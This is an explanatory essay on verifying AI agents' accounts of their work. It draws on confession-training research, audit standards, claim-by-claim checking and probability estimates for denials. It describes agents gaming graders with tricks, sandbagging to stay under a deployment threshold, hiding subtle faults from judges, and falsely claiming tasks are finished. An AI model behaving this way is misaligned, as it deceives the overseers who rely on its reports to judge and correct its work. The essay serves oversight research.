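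This works only if admitting a fault earns more than hiding it, and Barak and colleagues explain why it might. Suppose a programming task is so hard that a genuine solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training on the main answer then favours the trick. The confession is an easier task, because the model no longer has to solve the problem. Honesty pays whenever

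P(the judge accepts an honest admission) > P(the judge accepts a false denial).

Even if a denial would fool the judge half the time, admitting the trick is the better choice when the judge is more likely than not to accept the admission. The model can usually get it accepted by pointing to the trick. This is also easier for the judge, which can check the stated fault without searching the whole answer for others.

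An experiment with a judge that was bad at counting supports the argument. The model had to answer requests that set the number of words in each sentence. It learned tricks such as putting "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the judge became worse at spotting failures. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

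Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed must be higher. If the model had misbehaved in half of the cases, that share would be 8.8%. OpenAI describes the work as a limited-scale proof of concept.

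The results varied by type of failure. In a later training run, Barak and colleagues compared confessions from before and after training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, training generally made it more likely to identify the misbehaviour as a failure and less likely to say it was unsure.

The exception was a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), where confessions appeared to get worse. In this test, the model learns that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50%. The researchers read the apparent misses and found that in most of them, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it had done so to stay under the threshold.

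Most failures to confess in OpenAI's original experiments came from honest confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. Confession training offers little help here, because it rewards the model for reporting what it believes. If the agent in the sales example wrongly believes the failed tests ruled out the time zone, it doesn't know there is a mistake to confess.

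A confession also follows a fixed form, and Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might answer every question on it honestly but reveal nothing about matters the form leaves out. Reasoning text is less restricted. They gave a monitoring model either the reasoning text or the confession and asked it, among other things, whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer. In many cases the monitor did worse with the confession. They note that the comparison was imperfect because the tests concerned influences, while the confessions were about wrongdoing.

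Other researchers have tried to get accurate reports without training the same weights for both tasks. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays off while the model writes its main answer, so training the reporter can't alter that answer. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's activations to predict whether it is about to claim success falsely, and prompts the agent to review its steps if the risk is high. This reduced such claims by an average of 40.6%. The experiments used small open-weight models and created many of the failures by breaking tools or withholding files, so it isn't clear how much the method would help with the long but feasible reviews in OverclaimBench.

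### When the judge cannot verify a confession

Critics of confession training accept that it may work for crude cheating but doubt that honesty will remain the easiest option for a model. A false statement that nothing went wrong can be as hard to check as the original answer. As models get better at predicting what a judge will find, they may learn which faults they can hide without being caught.

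The danger is greatest with subtle faults. Suppose the judge would discover a hidden fault 1% of the time, but misunderstand an honest explanation of it 10% of the time and mark the confession as inaccurate. If both outcomes carry the same penalty, the model does better by hiding the fault and confessing to something trivial. With a crude trick the figures would be reversed, because the judge could easily follow an explanation.

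Training may also teach a model to report what the judge would conclude about its actions instead of honestly reporting what it did. Both kinds of report earn the same reward when the judge is right, but matching the judge's conclusion earns more when the judge is wrong, so continued training could strengthen that habit. The resulting confessions would look accurate in any test that relied on the same judge.

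Developers can make hiding a fault riskier by giving the judge more computing time than the model and penalising omissions heavily. They can also set tasks with a hidden way to cheat that they know about, and reward the model for admitting that it used it. This lets them check confessions that a judge could not have verified unaided. Such training helps with other faults only if the habit of confessing carries over to them, and a model that recognises these tasks as traps might be honest only in them. Critics add that developers can test confessions only on misbehaviour that models actually show. If all of that misbehaviour has been mild, developers learn little from the tests about whether a model would confess to something serious.

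### What the rates imply for stated reasons

None of these percentages measures how often agents give false reasons for their actions. An agent can usually check its context to report which files it read, but it may have no similar record of why it made an edit, since researchers haven't settled how well models can know their own reasons. That suggests the reasons agents give are less accurate than their reports of actions. But they could also be more accurate, because an agent has less obvious benefit from giving a false reason for changing a join than from claiming that unfinished work is finished. The studies don't show which difference matters more.

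A log can still rule out some reasons. Suppose the agent in the sales example said it changed the join because the tests kept failing after it restored the time-zone setting. The log shows no test between those two steps, so that can't have been the reason. But the log can't confirm a reason, because an agent acting for a different reason could have left the same log.

Stated reasons often contain a diagnosis that someone can test separately. Of the 339 admitted problems that Yang, He and colleagues classified, 25 were claims about what caused some technical behaviour when the evidence did not establish the cause. In one, an agent trying to restore sound to an application said that a particular audio component carried no data, though nothing it had observed singled out that component. An engineer could test the component, and if it did carry data, the diagnosis would be wrong. The agent might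 still have made its change because it believed the diagnosis, just as the agents in the Hugging Face incident acted on a false belief about the scorer.

An agent's accuracy on checkable claims is only weak evidence that the reasons it gives in the same report are accurate. An agent can list its edits correctly by describing its log, without knowing why it made them. Errors are stronger evidence. If an agent claims to have read a file it never opened, a reader has grounds to doubt any reason that depends on the file, and some grounds to doubt the rest of the report.

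Training could widen the gap between how accurately agents report their actions and how accurately they report their reasons. If a developer rewards accurate reports but can verify only actions, agents have a direct incentive to describe their actions correctly, but not their reasons. Reports of reasons might still improve if honesty about actions carries over to them. It did not reliably carry over in the sandbagging test, where the model often admitted to giving wrong answers without stating that it had wanted to score below 50%.

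## How to combine the account with the records

Someone who has to accept or reject an agent's work usually has a log that leaves some questions open and a report from the agent that may be wrong. There is no agreement on how to use the report. The reviewer could exclude it from the evidence, require the agent to give a reason for every action, use the report as a guide to the records, or treat it as testimony that needs corroboration.

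### Four ways to treat the account

There is a good case for ignoring an agent's report when deciding whether its work is finished. Jarmak describes a system in which the report can only mark an attempt as "outcome ready", and the task counts as complete only when independent evidence supports it. An agent then gains nothing from a more convincing report, and a lie does no more damage than a sincere mistake. Jarmak also describes 1,750 runs by four models, in which one model submitted work every time but an external check accepted only 44% of it.

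However, an independent check covers only what someone thought to test. In the sales example, the tests would pass and the employee would accept the repair without hearing about the supplier's chat or the time-zone setting. Jarmak distinguishes two ways the check itself can go wrong. The checking program may not have run properly on the right version of the work, or it may have run properly but be unable to tell good work from bad.

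If an agent must give a reason for every action, a reviewer can examine the reason as well as the result. Lumbroso argues that a justification should be part of the decision, because people who justify themselves afterwards to an audience whose expectations they know tend to rationalise. He points out that New Jersey judges who decide civil cases without a jury must state their findings and conclusions. The state's Supreme Court once reversed a judgment because the judge had not explained how he estimated the sum he awarded. If agents that supervise other agents also give reasons for their approvals, anyone with the necessary knowledge can examine those reasons, and the level above does not have to take a bare approval on trust.

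The requirement adds text to every call, including the many routine ones. Lumbroso warns that any such form becomes "ceremony" if nobody checks what agents write in it. Unchecked reasons may even do harm. He cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

An employee can save reading by using the report as a guide. Given "Fixed the join; all tests pass", the employee knows to look for an edit to the join and a later test run. Even a false claim is useful, because the employee will look for the test run and not find it. But an employee who follows the report checks only what the agent mentioned. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a model only the final reports and asked it to list the types of action each one implied, it recovered about a fifth of the log.

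Treating the report as testimony means giving it weight according to what the agent could have known, what it might gain from a false statement, and whether other evidence agrees. This is the only one of the four approaches that gives any weight to claims no record covers, such as what the supplier wrote in the chat. It also takes the most work, because someone has to find the other evidence and judge how much it supports. If there is none, the employee has only an impression of how reliable the agent is, and a detailed account can seem well supported just because nothing has contradicted it yet.

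The four approaches differ mainly on claims that no record can settle. Under all four, the employee should rely on the log for a claim like "all tests pass".

### Statements from management in a financial audit

Financial auditors have detailed rules for combining testimony with records. They check a company's accounts against documents such as contracts and bank statements, but managers know things that the documents don't show. Before the auditors report, the managers sign a letter of statements called written representations.

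IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 580* (2018), the Irish regulator's edition of the international standard on managers' letters to auditors, requires managers to state that they have given the auditor all relevant information and that the accounts reflect every transaction. The auditor has to ask because no amount of other evidence can show that managers have handed over everything relevant. The US equivalent, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 2805*, includes a statement that there are no unrecorded transactions and no undisclosed side agreements, written or oral. An employee who asks an agent whether it contacted anyone outside the logged channels is asking for the same kind of statement.

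According to IAASA, asking for a written statement may also make managers think harder than they would about a spoken one, and may alert the auditor to a problem if they refuse or change the wording.

Under ISA 580, written representations are necessary evidence but never sufficient on their own for any matter they cover. Even reliable representations don't reduce the other evidence the auditor must gather. The PCAOB likewise says they complement other procedures but don't replace them. An auditor who has examined a company's dealings with related parties, such as its directors' other businesses, must still ask for a statement about those dealings even if the examination found nothing wrong.

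If other evidence contradicts a statement from managers, ISA 580 requires the auditor to investigate and reconsider how far to rely on their other statements. The auditor must decline to give any opinion on the accounts if managers withhold the required statements about their responsibilities, or if doubts about their integrity make those statements unreliable.

A letter from managers can't make up for missing access either. Under AS 2805, an auditor who can't carry out a necessary check on a material matter must qualify the opinion or decline to give one, even if managers have made a statement about it. By the same standard, an employee who has an agent's summary of the supplier's chat would still have to ask for the transcript.

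These professional rules don't show how often managers' statements are true or guarantee that auditors use the statements well. According to the *Basis for Conclusions* written by staff of the IAASB, the international board that issues ISA 580, the board began revising the standard in 2004 partly because of concerns that auditors were relying on these letters too much.

### Plans and intentions

The correct accounting sometimes depends on what managers intend, so the standards also cover a question close to why an agent acted. For example, a company may classify a bond as "held to maturity" if it intends and is able to keep the bond until the issuer repays it. A bank statement can show that the company owns the bond, but not that it plans to keep it. The PCAOB gives the example of a company that plans to close a line of business. If the auditor can't find enough other evidence of the plan,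 a written statement from the managers provides evidence of their intent.

IAASA accepts that an auditor may be unable to gather enough evidence about an intention without such a statement, but does not allow the auditor to rely on the statement alone. It suggests four things to consider, and each has a rough counterpart when an agent states a purpose for changing the join.

| What the auditor may consider | Counterpart for the agent |
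|---|---|
| Whether the company has carried out its stated intentions in the past | Whether this model's stated purposes have fitted its actions in other runs |
| The company's reasons for its choice | Whether the stated reason would justify changing the join |
| Whether the company is able to do what it says | Whether the agent had the necessary information and permissions at the time |
| Any other information that conflicts with the stated intention | Any step in the log that does not fit the stated purpose |

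A false statement could pass all four, but they can still expose some false statements and give the employee a basis for judging the rest.

### Where the comparison with agents fails

When managers state a plan, such as keeping a bond or closing a business, later events can show whether the company carried it out. But the employee is asking about the purpose of an edit the agent has already made, and no later event will confirm that purpose.

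Managers also sign the letter in their own names, and they can lose their jobs or be sued if a statement in it is false. An agent has no comparable stake in its report. Its developer might use an error in the report for training, but that is a weaker reason to believe what this agent says about this run.

A manager's refusal to sign a statement is a warning to the employee who requested the signature. Employees seldom get that warning from an agent, because it will usually supply whatever statement they request.

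Managers date their letter as close as practicable to the auditor's report so that it covers recent events, but an agent may have lost its reasoning text or early tool results by the end of a task. The employee should therefore ask the agent for its reasons during the work and keep the final report for the outcome.

Auditors may ask managers to confirm that they made suitable enquiries before signing. An agent can similarly prepare by rereading its log, which should make its list of actions more accurate. But if it takes the list from the log, the log can't corroborate the list. The agent's statement and a supplier's transcript would be better evidence together, provided the agent made its statement without having seen the transcript.

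The employee can often rerun the agent's model without a particular source and see whether its choice changes. This is an advantage over an auditor, who can't put the same managers through the same year again with one fact changed.

### Checking a report claim by claim

Suppose the employee in the sales example asks for a fuller report and receives this invented one:

"I ran the tests before changing anything. The old join dropped orders from unlisted suppliers, so I changed it. The rest of the script is unchanged. All tests pass, and the monthly totals are now correct."

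The employee first splits the report into claims that can be true or false independently. The second sentence contains three such claims, which are a diagnosis of the fault, an action, and a reason for the action. The employee then sorts the claims by kind to see what evidence each one needs. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to sort claims into 12,831 about actions, 6,561 about outcomes and 1,075 about things the agent had not done. Their categories don't cover reasons or diagnoses, so the employee has to add a category for each.

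Each claim then receives one of four verdicts:

- *Confirmed* means that a record shows what the agent claims.
- *Contradicted* means that a record is incompatible with the claim.
- *Unsupported* means that nothing found so far supports the claim, although an available record or a practical test could settle it.
- *Uncheckable* means that no available record or practical test could settle the claim.

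The employee matches actions to entries in the log and outcomes to the check that verified them.

| Claim | Kind | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ran the tests before changing anything | Action | It edited the time-zone setting at step 3 and first ran the tests at step 4 | Contradicted |
| The old join dropped orders from unlisted suppliers | Diagnosis | Nobody has yet run the old script on such an order | Unsupported |
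| The agent changed the join | Action | Step 7 | Confirmed |
| It did so because of the dropped orders | Reason | Other reasons fit the same log | Uncheckable |
| The rest of the script is unchanged | Non-action | The file versions differ only in the join | Confirmed |
| All tests pass | Outcome | They passed at step 8, and no edit followed | Confirmed |
| The monthly totals are correct | Outcome | No step compared them with another source | Unsupported |

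Small differences in wording can change the verdict on a claim. The comparison of file versions confirms that the rest of the script is unchanged. But if the agent had written "I changed nothing else", that would have been false, because it changed the time-zone setting in step 3 and changed it back in step 5.

The employee can check the unsupported claims by calculating one month's totals from the invoices and running the old script on an order from an unlisted supplier. The results will change both verdicts to "confirmed" or "contradicted". The agent's stated reason would remain uncheckable even if its diagnosis proved correct, because rerunning the model shows only what it tends to do.

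Software can match some claims to log entries, but a good match must involve the right kind of action at the right time, as well as a shared name. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched each claim that named a file or command to the first log entry whose target contained that name. Taken literally, this rule would pair a claim that the agent edited the report script with step 1, where the agent only read it.

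The model that judged the remaining claims often erred in the agent's favour, so anyone using a model for this should recheck its favourable verdicts first.

### From the log back to the report

Checking the report's claims can't reveal what the report leaves out, so the employee also searches the log for consequential actions that no claim mentions. These include actions that send information outside the company, spend money, destroy something, or could change whether the employee accepts the work.

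Software can narrow the search by flagging irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's collection, 1,148 of the 355,942 actions matched a pattern for such commands. That is about one in 310, so an ordinary session would contain few enough for a person to review. But this filter would miss the supplier's chat, because opening a web page looks harmless.

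In the sales example, the agent's report doesn't need to mention that it read the script and the wiki page. It should have mentioned the time-zone change, because there may be a second fault that the employee still needs to find. The most important omission is the chat at step 6, since the agent may have given information to the supplier or taken instructions from it.

It's best to begin with an open question, such as "What did you and the supplier discuss?", because if the employee asks whether they discussed account numbers, the agent can just say yes. Suppose the agent answers that the supplier gave it two new account numbers and that it sent the supplier no customer data. Both claims are unsupported but checkable if the employee can ask the supplier for a transcript. They are uncheckable if the supplier has deleted its copy and nobody else kept one.

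An agent can make omissions easier to find by listing what it did not check. Lumbroso describes a convention that every report of finished work must name what the agent left unverified. By this rule, the agent in the example should have written that it had not compared the totals with the invoices. Lumbroso adds that such a disclosure needs checking too, because an agent can admit to a minor gap and leave out a serious one.

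### Software that links claims to evidence

Doing all this by hand takes time, and researchers have begun to build tools for it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside an agent and turns its session into a graph. A reviewer can follow the graph's links from one of the agent's claims back to the files, commands and tests behind it.

The program first copies the messages, tool calls and results from the session's transcript, using fixed rules and keeping a reference to the source of each. A language model then groups these records into units of work, groups the units into phases such as inspection or validation, and labels the links between them. A link may show, for instance, that a step used or produced a file, that a test checked a change, or that a result supports a claim. The agent doesn't have to describe its own work for this, because the program reads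 the records an ordinary session leaves.

Kim and colleagues demonstrate the program on two Codex sessions. In one, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The function finds a shortest path that visits given points in order. The agent reported one passing test run in its final status, but the graph showed which tests covered which behaviour. An early run had tested the paths themselves, and the agent had later added a check for missing points with its own test. A reviewer could therefore see how much the agent's claim of success covered.

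In the other session, an agent looked for daily patterns in air-quality measurements. The graph linked the reported pattern to a plot and tables, and linked the plot and tables to the script that made them. It also showed that the script failed on its first run because an optional software package was missing, and it showed how the agent fixed the problem.

The evaluation consists of only these two examples. Kim and colleagues do not report how many links were wrong, whether the same session would produce the same graph twice, or whether reviewers caught more errors with the program than without it. They warn that the parts the model builds can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so the display lets a reviewer open the original records and see how the program built the graph.

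A "supports" link in this graph is one model's opinion that some evidence justifies another model's claim. That opinion can be too generous, so a reviewer should open the record behind any link that matters. A missing link may be more revealing, but highlighting unsupported claims is one of the improvements Kim and colleagues leave for later.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich list similar tools for scientific agents and web agents, and one that links each claim to the output of a tool call as the agent writes the claim. They also summarise three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who found that people struggled to verify an agent's work from a plain list of its actions. An interface designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. Claim-to-evidence graphs could have the same effect, so an evaluation should count the errors reviewers find as well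 as ask whether they like the display.

### What a denial is worth

Suppose the employee asks whether the agent contacted anyone outside the company in a way that no available record would show, and the agent says no. The more often an agent that had made such contact would admit it, the more this answer should reassure the employee.

In a hypothetical example, agents make unrecorded contact in 10% of runs like this one. Agents that made contact admit it 60% of the time, and agents that made no contact always deny it. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 runs at that admission rate and at a rate of 20%.

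| | 60% admit contact | 20% admit contact |
|---|---|---|
| Contact, admitted | 60 | 20 |
| Contact, denied | 40 | 80 |
| No contact, denied | 900 | 900 |
| Share of denials that are false | 40/940, or 4.3% | 80/980, or 8.2% |

A denial therefore lowers the probability of contact from 10% to about 4.3% in the first case, but only to about 8.2% in the second. More generally, if *p* is the probability of contact before asking and *a* is the share of agents with contact that admit it, then

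P(contact | denial) = p(1 − a) / (1 − pa).

If no agent ever admitted contact, a denial would leave the probability of contact at 10%. For a denial to lower it to 1%, about 91% of the agents that made contact would have to admit it.

A second denial adds almost no evidence, because an agent that denied contact after losing that step from its context will probably deny it again, and so will one that is hiding the contact. If the two answers were independent, the second denial would lower the 4.3% to about 1.7%.

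The calculation also assumes that agents never admit to contact that didn't happen. Suppose 5% of the agents without contact wrongly say they made contact. With the 60% admission rate, 60 of every 1,000 runs would produce a true admission and 45 a false one, so an admission would be correct only about 57% of the time. The employee should therefore confirm an admission with the other party before acting on it.

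To use real figures, a company would need runs in which the agent did make contact, a record of the contact that is independent of the agent, and the agent's answer to the question. With few runs, the estimated admission rate would be imprecise. If agents admitted contact in 12 of 20 such runs, the 95% confidence interval for the admission rate would be about 36% to 81%. Even if the 10% starting figure were exact, the probability of contact after a denial could then be anywhere from 2.1% to 6.6%.

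How low the probability needs to be depends on how much harm the contact could have done. An employee might accept a 4% chance that the agent asked a supplier a harmless question, but not a 4% chance that it sent out customers' bank details.

### Why accuracy on checkable claims may not carry over

An agent's other claims usually can't be trusted just because the ones with records are all correct. That inference would work if the checkable claims were like a random sample of everything the agent says, but they are mostly about things the agent can look up before it writes. An agent that copied its actions from the log and made up its reasons would get every checkable claim right.

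Under the auditing standards, a contradicted statement casts doubt on the others, but reliable statements don't replace other evidence. An employee who followed these rules would trust the agent's answer about the chat less because of its false claim about running the tests first. The employee would also ask the supplier before accepting that answer, even though three of the agent's other claims were confirmed.

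A company can better estimate how often an agent's normally uncheckable claims are wrong by making them checkable in some runs. For a sample of supplier chats, it could arrange with the supplier to keep a transcript that the agent can't read. A reviewer then compares the agent's description of each chat with the transcript. If 5 of 50 descriptions contain a serious error, the company has some basis for expecting a similar rate in other chats with suppliers. The estimate would be too favourable if agents described chats more carefully when they could tell that someone was keeping a transcript.

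Reasons are harder to check by sampling, because no transcript records why an agent made an edit. A model's stated reasons deserve more trust if its explanations predict its behaviour in reruns, but it could still be wrong about why it made a particular edit.
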